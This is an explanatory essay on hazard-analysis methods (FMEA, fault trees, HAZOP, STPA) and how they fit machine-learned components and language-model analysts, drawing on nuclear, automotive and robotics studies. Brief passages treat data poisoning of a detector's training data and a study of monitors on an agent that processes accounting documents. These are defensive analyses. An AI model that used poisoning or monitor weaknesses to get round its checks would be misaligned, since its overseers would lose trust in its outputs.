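Leveson's main example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor by warming it with ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. Early tests had found no such reaction, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. When liquid rose too high in a connected vessel, an automatic protection system closed the gas outlet to keep the liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose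 too fast for the relief devices. Every safety device worked as designed until the reactor burst. A failure rate for the protection system would have measured only how reliably it closed the outlet.

A software error is present in every copy of a program from the start but does harm only under particular conditions, so its failure rate depends on how people use the program. The NRC's *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee* (2015) records the conclusion of a discussion among the commission's safety advisers, staff and industry engineers that software defects cause some digital systems to fail, but that "software does not in isolation have failure modes". This makes FMEA awkward to apply to software, because it needs a list of failure modes. NRC staff found six versions of FMEA for software and no sound technical basis for requiring any of them.

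Attendees at the same meeting also heard about an attempt to measure a failure rate by testing. Researchers ran about 10,000 simulated accidents through a control system of the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. In one run, the system did not send the shutdown signal when it should have. They repeated that test case about 100 times and never saw the failure again. One failure in 10,000 runs gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 2,100. That bound applies only to that mix of simulated accidents and excludes failures of the hardware or operating system. It is also little help to a designer, who needs to know what triggers a fault to remove it.

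Failure rates still have some use. Ray Torok of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, pointed out to the NRC's advisers that faulty software can be safe if something else in the plant catches its errors, and that fault-free software can cause trouble if its specification is wrong (*Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, 2013). EPRI still included digital controls in PRAs, with a high allowance for common-cause failure where parallel channels ran the same software. An engineer from the reactor company AREVA told the 2014 meeting that digital failures add little to the total chance that, say, a valve will malfunction. A rough estimate may be good enough for a known failure of that kind.

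### STPA on a train door

STPA rests on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, issues commands based on a process model, its representation of the current state of what it controls. Feedback keeps the process model up to date. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because a process model is wrong. At Moerdijk, for example, the operators thought the alarms and pressure swings were normal for a restart. They could not see how fast the temperature was rising, so they added more heat.

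The theory treats broken parts as only one of several reasons for losing control. It also covers managers and regulators. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) applies an early version of STPA to the public water system in Ontario, including the government bodies that oversaw it.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes a train door controller simple enough to show how STPA works.

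The first step is to name the losses and hazards. Here the loss is death or injury to passengers. Three hazards could lead to it: the doors are open while the train is moving, the doors close on somebody, or the doors stay shut when people need to get out.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure. The controller sends "open" and "close" commands to an actuator, which moves the door. A door sensor reports the door's position, and external sensors report the train's position and any emergency.

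The third step is to look for unsafe control actions by checking each command against the four kinds.

| Command | Missing | Causes a hazard when given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stops too soon or lasts too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Doors stay shut during a fire at a platform | Doors open between stations | Doors open just before the train stops | Doors stop moving before the gap is wide enough |
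| Close | Doors stay open as the train leaves | Doors close on a passenger | Doors close only after the train has started | Doors keep pushing against a trapped arm |

Each entry can become a requirement, for example that the controller must never open the doors while the train is moving.

In the fourth step, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. The doors might open between stations because the wheels have locked and are sliding on wet rails, causing a sensor to report that the train has stopped. Or the software might open the doors when a passenger pulls the emergency handle, because its requirements say to do so in an emergency. Passengers could then fall out even though every part was working to its specification. The analyst also asks how the doors could move without a proper command, for example because of an electrical fault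 in the actuator.

An FMEA of the door would have rows for a faulty sensor and a jammed actuator, but no obvious row for a working emergency signal that opens the doors while the train is moving. Once designers see this scenario, they can require the train to stop before the emergency signal opens the doors.

An analyst could carry out the first three steps even for a controller that learned its behaviour from data, because those steps require only a list of the commands it can give. The fourth step would be harder, since nobody could read the controller's rules to see how it would respond to the handle. The analyst would have to assume that the controller might open the doors, then look for an external safeguard, such as a mechanical lock that holds the doors shut above walking pace.

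### Tests with a hidden accident

Comparisons are most informative when the organisers know of a real accident and the analysts do not. EPRI ran one on a nuclear plant's high-pressure coolant injection system. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes it as a blind study of which method could identify the accident. Teikari reports that the methods included fault trees, event trees, HAZOP, FMEA and STPA, and that only STPA produced a scenario for an accident that had happened on that plant design.

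The result is impressive, but it concerns a single accident, and Teikari's source for it is a primer by STPA's developers. The EPRI team may not have been independent of those developers either, since the attendance list for its 2013 presentation includes a John Thomas of EPRI, presumably the co-author of the *STPA Handbook*.

According to the 2014 minutes, EPRI compared six approaches and found that analysts had to combine several of them rather than rely on STPA alone. The four main ones were event trees, STPA and two kinds of FMEA. A design FMEA starts from the failure of a component, while a functional FMEA starts from an effect on the plant and works back to the causes.

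Williams and Clark report in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees* that EPRI and Sandia National Laboratories judged techniques by whether analysts could use them to describe the whole plant, rank its risks, find failure modes specific to digital equipment, trace new interactions and their effects, and show how the digital and other parts were connected. Fault trees and STPA each did well, but no technique met every need, and one that leads analysts to a hidden accident can still give them no way to rank what they find.

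Torok also thought that combining techniques could shorten an FMEA. An FMEA that starts from components produces many entries with no bearing on safety. He suggested that a 1,000-page FMEA might shrink to 100 pages if analysts first worked down from the losses they cared about. The figures were a guess, but a team with limited time has good reason to try this order.

Leveson (2026) describes another hidden-accident test, a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP on its carbon dioxide removal system and recommended 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later broke out. The HAZOP team had missed the need to cut off the seal gas when the methanator shut down. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire then analysed the same system, using only information from before the plant opened. It identified the causes of the fire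 and the corrective actions the plant had adopted afterwards.

The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well. Both teams included people with more than ten years' experience with their technique. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, but the HAZOP team paid too little attention to missing logic in the automation, missing feedback, conflicting commands and mistaken assumptions about what operators would do.

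Leveson considers this the most scientific comparison with HAZOP so far, but the test accident was one that the HAZOP team was already known to have missed, so only the STPA team could pass. EPRI's test was fairer in this respect, provided that the analysts using each method started without knowing about the accident. A fair comparison would include accidents that HAZOP teams had foreseen and prevented as well as ones they had missed, but prevented accidents are much harder to collect because they never happened. Leveson also reports how many actions the HAZOP produced but not how many the STPA produced, so readers cannot tell how much a plant would lose by switching from one to the other.

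### Comparisons without an answer key

In other studies nobody knew which hazards were real, so the researchers could only compare the analysts' lists with one another.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, each on a different system. One group applied STPA to train doors, FMEA to a car's anti-lock brakes and fault trees to an aircraft collision-warning system. The students had two hours' training in each technique and two hours for each analysis. Only five had any background in safety analysis. The students did not know what the researchers expected to find.

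The researchers counted the software safety requirements on each group's final list and the types of requirement it covered. The table gives the averages.

| Technique | Share of all requirements found | Share of all types covered | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure recall, which usually means the share of all correct answers that someone found. Here it is each technique's share of the total requirements from all three techniques, and the three figures add up to 100%. They would add up to more if two groups had found the same requirement and the total counted it once. At least two groups very likely wrote down the same requirement for a train door, so the total probably counts duplicates. If so, the measure shows only how long each list was.

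On that reading, the STPA lists were about 36% longer than the FMEA lists but took 23% more time, so the students using STPA produced only about 10% more per minute. They came close to the two-hour limit and might have added more with extra time.

The differences in length were statistically significant, but they are based on nine lists, three for each technique. The scoring of types may also have favoured STPA, because the researchers took some categories from Leveson's classification of control flaws. The experiment is reasonable evidence that beginners write more requirements with STPA, but it does not show whether those requirements would prevent more accidents.

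*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies both methods to a car system that warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. One author had already analysed the system with STPA. Another, with 20 years' experience in industry, then carried out an FMEA without looking at the earlier results. Both worked from the same description, drawn from patents and published papers, and took roughly the same time. They then matched the two lists of results themselves.

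The FMEA produced 21 hazards and the STPA 22. The paper reports that 13 appeared on both lists, 8 only in the FMEA and 9 only in the STPA, and concludes that the two methods gave similar results. In its detailed table, however, two broad STPA hazards each correspond to two narrower FMEA hazards, so the 13 shared FMEA hazards match only 11 STPA hazards, and 11 rather than 9 appeared only in the STPA.

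The lists differed more in content than in length. Three of the hazards found only with STPA involved the car braking unnecessarily. An STPA analyst has to ask whether giving each braking command could cause a hazard, while the FMEA analyst had concentrated on brakes that did not work. Only the FMEA included an attacker imitating a sensor, a failed switch from automatic to manual braking, and an overloaded operating system.

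The *STPA Primer* says that the causes found with STPA are a superset of those found with other techniques. The attacker is a counterexample, at least for this analyst. Some other differences come from how the authors sorted their findings. For instance, they count a faulty radar or camera as a hazard found only by FMEA, but the STPA lists that fault as a cause of a different hazard.

The overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of what both analysts missed. Of the 30 distinct hazards in the detailed table, 22 appear in the STPA, 19 in the FMEA and 11 in both. The FMEA thus contained half of the STPA's hazards. If it also contained half of all the hazards there were, the total would be

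22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38,

and both analysts missed eight. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The true total is probably higher, because obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists and make the search look more complete than it was. Neither list contained a single hazard that the authors classed as human error, although the system depends on how a driver reacts to a warning.

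Each method had only one analyst, so nobody can separate the effect of the technique from that of the person. But the study still supports using two techniques, or at least two people, because each list left out at least a quarter of the hazards that the two analysts found between them.

### Unsafe control actions in a fault tree

EPRI and Sandia combined STPA with fault trees, as they had recommended. Williams and Clark demonstrate the combination on a laboratory rig in which a pump sends water to a cooling tank and a valve regulates the level. The top event is the tank draining, which happens if the valve is open when it should be shut and the pump is not running.

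The ordinary fault tree had seven basic events, such as the pump failing to start. The analysts then used STPA to examine the commands sent by the digital equipment, including an operator's computer, a network switch and the controllers. They added the unsafe control actions they found to the tree, beneath the valve and the pump. One new event was the operator's computer sending an "open valve" signal when nobody needed the valve open. The enlarged tree had 30 basic events and 176 minimal cut sets.

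| Type of minimal cut set | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital only | 96 | 54% | A controller wrongly opens the valve, and the pump receives no command to start |
| Mixed | 68 | 39% | A controller wrongly opens the valve, and the pump breaks down |
| Hardware only | 12 | 7% | The valve sticks open, and the pump breaks down |

The paper's text gives 120 purely digital cut sets, which does not fit the total of 176. The table's figures do fit together, and they are what one would expect if the valve could be open because of any of 4 hardware faults or 12 unsafe control actions, and the pump could be off because of any of 3 hardware faults or 8 unsafe control actions. Any valve cause can combine with any pump cause, which gives 16 × 11 = 176 cut sets, of which 12 × 8 = 96 are purely digital, 4 × 3 = 12 are purely hardware and 68 are mixed. This reconstruction accounts for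 only 27 of the 30 basic events, but it is a good reason to prefer the table to the text.

The original tree contained only the 12 hardware cut sets. It missed 93% of the cut sets, but the share of risk it missed may be different. The number of cut sets depends partly on how finely the analysts divide the system. For example, if three devices can pass on the same wrong command, the analysts count three events. Some of the digital combinations may also be far less likely than a broken pump.

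The most useful result was that 18 of the digital cut sets involved only one device, either the operator's computer or the network switch. Each of these sets formally requires two separate events, but one faulty or hijacked computer could both open the valve and stop the pump, a common-cause failure. The analysis also showed that the fan's controller had no part in draining the tank, so engineers concerned only with that hazard could ignore the controller.

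None of this required a failure rate. The analysts gave every unsafe control action a probability of one only so that the fault-tree software would pick out the cut sets containing them. They also marked these actions as undeveloped events, meaning that their causes had not yet been analysed. The combined method therefore shows which commands matter most, but analysts still need the fourth step of STPA to work out how those commands might go wrong.

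The rig was small and produced no real heat, so it tested the procedure more than its value in a power plant. Williams and Clark report that U.S. plants tried the method in early 2019 and identified digital hazards that had caused a reactor shutdown. They do not say whether the analysts knew about the shutdown beforehand, which makes this weaker evidence than EPRI's blind test.

### The case against STPA

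A longer list of hazards is not necessarily better, and it takes more time to check. Teikari describes a 2012 thesis by Song, who applied STPA to a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada and compared the results with an earlier FMEA. The STPA produced more hazards, failure modes and causes, but none of the additions was particularly significant. The best counterargument is that the STPA analysts found something that mattered in both hidden-accident tests, though two accidents are too few to show how often that would happen.

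STPA also has no step for ranking what it finds. In the FMEA by Sulaman and colleagues, the analyst scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the scores to get a risk priority number of up to 125. Supporters of STPA can answer that such rankings are often poor. The attacker imitating a sensor scored 5 for severity but only 1 for likelihood and 3 for detection, giving 15, while several software defects scored 80. The likelihood score for an attack on a new system is a guess, and Sulaman and colleagues call the risk priority number misleading in some cases.

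Leveson defines risk in terms of how well the controls enforce safe limits. That definition does not determine which weak control a team with 200 findings should fix first. Without a base rate, the team could still sort the findings by the severity of the loss, as the STPA analyst of the collision system did, or look for commands that appear in many cut sets, as analysts at Sandia did.

Results also depend on the analyst. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, describes seminars and workshops where 59 NRC staff members learned STPA and used it to find real flaws in digital controls that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. But the participants also warned that the quality of an STPA depends on the competence of the people performing it, and that the NRC had no criteria for judging their competence or their results. A regulator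 would therefore have trouble judging whether an STPA submitted by a plant's owner was thorough.

Thomas replies that a small team with varied backgrounds can achieve consistent results. His evidence came mainly from group exercises and staff feedback, and he helped to develop STPA. Leveson complains that many published comparisons used inexperienced STPA teams. That may be true, but by arguing this she also concedes that skill matters a lot. FMEA also depends on the analysts' skill. Teikari notes that FMEA gives them no guidance on identifying failure modes, whereas STPA at least supplies a set of questions for each command.

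Much of the evidence favouring STPA comes from people who developed it. In 2004, for example, Leveson compared an STPA of an aircraft collision-avoidance system with a fault tree by the research organisation MITRE, and judged the STPA more complete. Sulaman and colleagues observe that STPA's developers had taken part in the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. The Sulaman study found no clear advantage for STPA, and the Stuttgart experiment found a moderate one.

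STPA's advantage was smaller in the two independent studies, but the researchers' independence may not be the reason. Those studies also used less experienced STPA analysts and had no real accident to test the analysts' findings against. An independent group could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving several expert teams per technique the designs of a dozen systems, only some of which later had accidents.

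Other analysts have also found hazards that an STPA had missed. Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a message to a system safety mailing list, recalls that in 2010 the computer scientist Daniel Jackson reanalysed an example from a book by Leveson. Jackson described the design in Alloy, a language precise enough for a computer to search the design for violations of a rule, and found problems that were not in the STPA. A member of Ladkin's research group then tried a third method and found more problems that Jackson seemed to have missed.

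Ladkin does not treat this as a reason to go back to older techniques, and counts STPA among the better methods now available. In 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched up and down without pilot command after leaving Perth, because of a software error that the usual analyses had missed and, in Ladkin's view, could never have identified. But almost anyone can improve on a published example, since they already know where the previous analyst stopped. Such exercises show that the first analysis was incomplete, but provide little evidence of how the new method would perform on a fresh design.

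Ladkin's main complaint about FMEA and fault trees is that analysts cannot reliably check whether they have finished. An STPA analyst can check that the table has an entry for every command and every kind of unsafe control action, but that check covers only the commands in the control structure. If the analyst leaves out a maintenance laptop that can also open the doors, the hazard will be missing even when every cell is full.

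## Machine-learned components: FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees

Developers build a machine-learned component by adjusting the internal numbers of a neural network until its outputs match a large set of examples, rather than by writing rules as a programmer does for an ordinary train door controller. The finished network may recognise a pipe in a camera image very reliably, but no single part of it performs that task.

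That leaves few parts to analyse with FMEA or fault trees. HAZOP is less affected because a trained network as a whole still has an intended function.

### HAZOP step by step

A HAZOP team includes people who know the system's design, operation and maintenance. They agree on the scope and divide the system into elements called nodes, each with a function. For each node, they list the attributes that can vary, such as the flow and temperature of a coolant, and combine each attribute with each guide word. For example, "more" with "temperature" means overheating, and "reverse" with "flow" means coolant running backwards. For every deviation that makes sense, the team records the causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and recommends changes where the safeguards look too weak.

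*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapts the procedure to robots by applying the guide words to diagrams and written descriptions of the robot's tasks. One of the robots was a motorised walking frame that helps elderly patients stand up. The standing-up task had nine conditions, such as the robot being in front of the patient. Applying six guide words to each condition gave 54 deviations to consider.

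One condition was that the battery held enough charge to lift the patient and help them sit down again. With the guide word "no", the robot starts lifting with too little charge and stops halfway, and the patient falls. The analyst recommended calculating worst-case power consumption in advance. With "other than", the battery is full but the robot misjudges the charge and refuses to start, which only confuses the patient. Neither row needed a failure rate for the battery, and Guiochet notes that likelihoods for such robots are usually too complex or impossible to obtain.

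The procedure produces many rows. In three robot projects, the analysts considered roughly 1,000 to 2,500 deviations and identified 16 to 28 hazards, and each project took less than half a month's work. Many deviations led to the same hazard. In one project the analyst found a meaningful interpretation for 45% of the deviations, and in another for only 6%, yet the second project produced the longer list of hazards. The robots were different, but the number of rows a team fills in is a poor measure of how thorough it was.

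### Guide words inside a trained network

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies HAZOP to an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a dock. YOLO, a widely used neural network, detects objects in the vehicle's camera images, and the vehicle uses these detections to plan its path. The analysis covers three levels: the whole vehicle, the process of developing the network, and the inside of the network. The paper keeps most of the usual HAZOP guide words and adds five: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered, and "incapable" for data that nobody can label.

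| Level | Function | Deviation | Hazard or threat | Cause | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Sending images to the detector | No action | Erratic trajectory | The camera briefly sends nothing | Acoustic guidance; keeping a safe distance when uncertain |
| Development | Labelling images | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | A person makes a mistake | Checking the labels |
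| Development | Collecting data | Attacked | Data poisoning | Somebody has contaminated the data | Checking where the data came from |
| Network | Extracting features | Wrong extracting | Wrong outputs | Unsuitable settings | Using explanation tools to locate the problem |

The entries for the vehicle are concrete, and their safeguards work regardless of why the images are missing. HAZOP also suits the development process, because labelling and data collection are human activities with a clear purpose. Before anyone trains the network, a team can ask what would happen if the labels were wrong.

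HAZOP guide words are of little use inside the network, because they describe deviations from a design intention and nobody intended a particular layer to find a particular feature. The finding that incorrect feature extraction leads to wrong outputs is true of any network, and an engineer can't use it to predict which objects the vehicle will overlook, or when.

The ordinary guide words are more useful at the boundary of the network, where its intended output is clear. An invented table for an underwater object detector might begin like this:

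| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The detector misses a pipe | The vehicle hits the pipe |
| As well as | It reports an obstacle that is not there | The vehicle swerves into a real one |
| Other than | It mistakes a gas tank for the dock | The vehicle tries to enter the tank |
| Late | It reports the pipe after the vehicle has begun to turn | The vehicle cannot stop in time |

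An analyst can write these rows without examining the network's internals, and can use each one to identify a safeguard, such as a sonar that stops the vehicle near any solid object. The rows don't show which images would cause the errors, so somebody has to look for those images by testing.

Qi and colleagues assume that hazards are easier to control at the higher levels, so a team can stop before analysing the inside of the network if every hazard already has a safeguard. That is sensible, but their suggestion that a hazard found at several nodes may occur more often is less convincing, because the number of nodes, like the number of cut sets, depends on how finely the analysts divided the system. They also connect the levels by matching guide words, so that "no localisation" in the software might explain "no action" by the vehicle. They acknowledge that this works only if the analysts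 happened to choose the same words.

### From a HAZOP table to a fault tree

One safeguard in the underwater study was to keep the network's reliability for critical objects above "X", but the study gave no value for X. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) sets out a way to find the value and check whether the network achieves it. The vehicle in the paper inspects underwater equipment such as pipelines and has to keep a safe distance from it.

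The analysis begins with HAZOP. In one row, the object detector passes a wrong value to the path planner because it misclassified an object, and the consequences include erratic navigation and collision. A HAZOP row can list several causes and consequences without showing how the causes lead to the consequences, so the next step is to write out each route as a chain of events. One chain runs from misclassification through three intermediate events to the loss of a safe distance.

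The end of the chain becomes the top event of a fault tree, and misclassification becomes one of its basic events. If analysts know the acceptable rate of the top event, they can work down the tree to find the vehicle's maximum acceptable misclassification rate. Dong and colleagues propose using the safety record of human divers and remote operators as the standard, but note that such records may be lacking.

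The probability for the learned component comes from tests, combined with an estimate of how people will use it. The method divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates the chance that an input falls into each cell and the chance that the network misclassifies it there, and adds the products:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Here Op₁ is the share of use that falls into the first cell, λ₁ is the misclassification rate in that cell, and λ is the overall rate per input. Suppose there are only three cells. The water is clear in 90% of images, with 0.1% misclassified; murky in 9%, with 2% misclassified; and full of glare in 1%, with 20% misclassified. The overall rate is 0.47%, and glare contributes the most even though it is the rarest condition. In a harbour where the shares are 60%, 35% and 5%, the same network has an overall rate of 1.76%, nearly four times as high.

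The method therefore needs data that represent real use. Dong and colleagues admit that training data often do not, because developers usually collect similar numbers of examples of each kind of object. Images also have too many possible cells to test every one, so for the vehicle the researchers compressed each image to eight numbers, estimated the pattern of use from those, and tested a sample.

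The method can also underestimate the error rate. In a small artificial example, the researchers divided a square into 62,500 cells and estimated a misclassification rate of 0.489%, with an upper bound of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence. But the same network got 1.8% of its ordinary test points wrong. In cells with no data, the method treats the network's most common answer as correct, so it misses errors that the network makes consistently. These missed errors could explain part of the gap, and the narrow margin between the estimate and its upper bound does not account for them.

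Finally, the risk per mission depends on the number of images processed and how the errors are distributed, as well as on the error rate per image. A vehicle that processes 10 images a second processes 36,000 in an hour, and at an error rate of 0.1% it misclassifies 36. The path planner can ignore scattered errors because the images before and after each one are classified correctly, but 36 consecutive errors would leave the vehicle unable to recognise the object for 3.6 seconds. The formula treats inputs as independent, but errors are likely to cluster because consecutive images of one pipe look much alike.

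### FMEA on one large driving model

The underwater vehicle has a separate detector and path planner, but some driving systems use one large model that turns camera images into a path for the car. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip maker Nvidia, explains why such models are difficult to analyse with FMEA and fault trees. The model's internal representations shift gradually instead of either working or failing, nobody can trace a clear chain of causes through millions of parameters, and the model's behaviour depends on context. A conventional fault tree would show the whole model as a single box.

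Their solution is to examine the model's internal parts as far as its architecture allows. They combined two published driving models into a reference design whose parts include an encoder that compresses the camera images, a denoiser that refines the model's predictions of the road ahead, and a trajectory planner. They then matched HAZOP-style guide words to AI failures. For example, "incorrect value" covers a denoiser that produces phantom pedestrians.

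This gives analysts parts to list, but those parts are less separate than pumps and valves. Developers may train several of them together, so one part may compensate for another's errors, and retraining can change both. An analyst outside the company may not know the architecture.

The study is more useful for the safeguards it suggests around the model. One component checks whether a proposed path is physically possible, and another estimates whether the model is in unfamiliar conditions. A third selects a path only if both checks pass. The physical check is the most independent of the three because it uses the laws of motion. Another proposed check is a learned model. If it was trained on data similar to the driving model's, both could miss the same unusual situations, which would be a common-cause failure.

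### Is "hallucination" a failure mode?

An FMEA entry has to make clear which job a part or function fails to do, as in "the vision system reports a pedestrian where there is none." "Hallucination" alone is too vague because it covers many kinds of failure, with different effects and remedies in different systems.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes an FMEA for AI that lists 12 failure modes, each with causes, warning signals and controls. For hallucination, the signals include missing citations, and the controls include checks on where information came from. These suit an assistant that writes reports, and one of the paper's examples is a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained nonexistent references. A car's perception system can also hallucinate, for example by detecting a pedestrian who isn't there, but its output has no citations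 to check.

Other entries in these tables are causes rather than failure modes. Pan and colleagues list drift, a change in the data or the world since training, which does harm only if the system then gets something wrong. Pitale and colleagues list outdated training data, but the failure mode is that the car does not recognise an electric scooter. Pan and colleagues also list "unsafe actions", which is closer to a hazard and has excessive permissions among its causes.

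Some of this confusion is built into FMEA, because the effect of a failure at one level is a failure mode at the next. A phantom pedestrian is an effect of an error in the network, a failure mode of the vision system and a cause of sudden braking. Analysts can avoid the confusion by choosing a level and writing each entry as a function and a deviation, as in HAZOP. They also have to trace each effect far enough to show how it could cause harm. For phantom pedestrians, the "effect" column in HySAFE-AI contains only "false object/obstacle detection", which repeats the failure mode. The emergency manoeuvre that could cause a crash appears only in the discussion of the scores.

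Even with better wording, separate rows are poor at showing how failures connect, a weakness that Apollo 13 exposed. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. Looked at separately, none of the three appears to have failed. Pan and colleagues also warn against multiplying the reliabilities of several AI agents as if they were independent, since agents that run on the same model tend to fail together.

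### Ranking by guesswork

The FMEA of the collision-warning system used the risk priority number, which is usually the product of scores from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. For a new AI model, nobody has the data to choose between an occurrence score of 2 and one of 3, but that choice can change which hazard ranks first. A severe hazard that scores 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 ranks below a milder one that scores 4 × 5 × 4 = 80. With an occurrence score of 3, the severe hazard would score 90 and rank first.

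The multiplication also treats the scores as measurements. A severity of 10 may stand for several deaths and a severity of 5 for a minor injury, but the formula counts the first as only twice as bad as the second.

Pitale and colleagues based their scores on expert judgement. The last column gives the number they expect after adding safeguards.

| Entry | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | With safeguards |
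|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom objects caused by reduced numerical precision | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Misjudged motion of other road users | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Outdated training data | 9 | 6 | 4 | 216 | 54 |
| Phantom objects from other causes | 9 | 6 | 3 | 162 | 54 |
| Missed road features caused by reduced numerical precision | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 | 50 |
| Physically impossible manoeuvres | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 | 50 |
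| Misunderstood text commands | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Corrupted training data | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 | 40 |

All entries with the highest severity rank below those with a severity of 9. A right-angle turn at motorway speed scores 150, while outdated training data scores 216. Raising the turn's occurrence and detection scores by one point each would bring its total to 240 and move it to third place.

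The improvement in the last column comes entirely from lowering the detection score to 1 in every row. That makes sense for a monitor that rejects impossible paths. But fresh training data and cleaner labels would make failures rarer, not easier to detect, so they should have lowered the occurrence score. The detection scores before and after are both guesses, so the fall from 252 to 63 is not a measured improvement.

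A team with no failure data can use the FMEA table without multiplying the ratings together. Engineers can judge severity fairly well, because it depends mostly on the car and the road. They can sort the entries by severity, ask what would catch each failure before it did harm, and leave occurrence blank until tests provide a figure.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses FMEA differently, to sort problems that monitors have already found in a running AI system. It replaces the detection score with exposure, meaning how much of the system a problem affects and for how long. The researchers tested the method on 220 runs of an early-stage agent that processed accounting documents, some with deliberately planted errors. The method sent 10,210 findings to automatic tracking and 243 to people.

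That saves a lot of work, but the monitors could not tell documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in the connections between the agent's parts masked the effect of the planted errors. The test therefore showed that the method could shorten the list of problems, but not that the shorter list included the errors worth finding. Boston and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers should fix the connections before trying to detect individual errors.

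### Language models as hazard analysts

Filling in thousands of rows is tedious, and several groups have tried using language models to do it. The largest test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used 3,000 cases from industrial safety analyses of road vehicles. In these analyses, engineers rate the severity of a hazardous event, the driver's exposure to the situation, and controllability (how easily people could avoid harm). They then look up the required safety level in a table instead of multiplying scores. The levels run from A to D, with a category below them for events that need no special safety measures.

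Nine language models received a description of each driving situation and had to describe the hazardous event, identify the people at risk and supply the ratings. The paper reports that the models often wrote plausible accounts of hazards but rated the risks poorly. The best score for predicting the safety level was 0.261, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common levels equally. A few simple rules based on speed, visibility and similar facts scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

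The models sometimes made the dangerous error of classifying events in levels A to C as needing no special measures. Asking them to write out their reasoning first raised the share of these events they misclassified this way from 14.9% to 41.0%. Models could also be too cautious. In one case, a slowing car was 33 metres from someone crossing the road. The engineers chose level B because they thought the driver could easily avoid a collision, but the model rated the situation as hard to control and chose level D.

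In their written accounts, the models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but none scored above 0.2 out of 1 for the causal chain leading to the hazardous event. They tended to leave out details such as a slope or the distance to the next car. Some of the lost marks may be unfair, because in a published example the engineers' answer mentions a downhill road but the summary of the situation does not.

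SAFARI cannot show whether language models add to the list of hazards, because every case starts from the same malfunction, in which a vehicle produces drive force when it should not. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) gave a model more freedom, using GPT-4o to help apply STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. The model suggested possible stakeholders, what each could lose and how. For less than $2, it produced 1,159 hazards, which the researchers merged into 50 with the model's help.

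The three software researchers say they would not have thought of many of these themselves, such as an app that recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. The model therefore widened their list, although a park ranger might have quickly named that hazard. Some other entries, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing features and not hazards.

A program can force a language model to be systematic. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that creates a blank entry for every command and every kind of unsafe control action, and makes the model fill it in or justify leaving it out. Models from five companies produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But the model draws the control structure diagram itself, and the tool, like STPA, misses anything left out of that diagram.

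The researchers also had the tool analyse its own design, and counted how many of their 29 safety principles reappeared in the results. A stronger pair of models recovered 26 and a weaker pair 15. This suggests that better models make better analysts, but the count measures how well they reproduce what the researchers already knew. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (2026) describes another approach, in which language models extract components from architecture diagrams and predict how they might fail, and people then check the results. Starting from a diagram has the same weakness as FMEA itself, because nothing prompts the model to consider connections missing from the diagram.

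None of these studies tested whether a language model could find a hazard that experienced analysts had missed. EPRI's hidden-accident test would be a good template for such an experiment, if the accident were too recent or too obscure to appear in the training data. Until someone runs one, a team that gets similar lists from two language models should not conclude that the lists are nearly complete. The models have probably learned from much of the same text, so they are likely to overlook the same hazards.

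## Coding agents inside an AI company: analysing control and everyday practice

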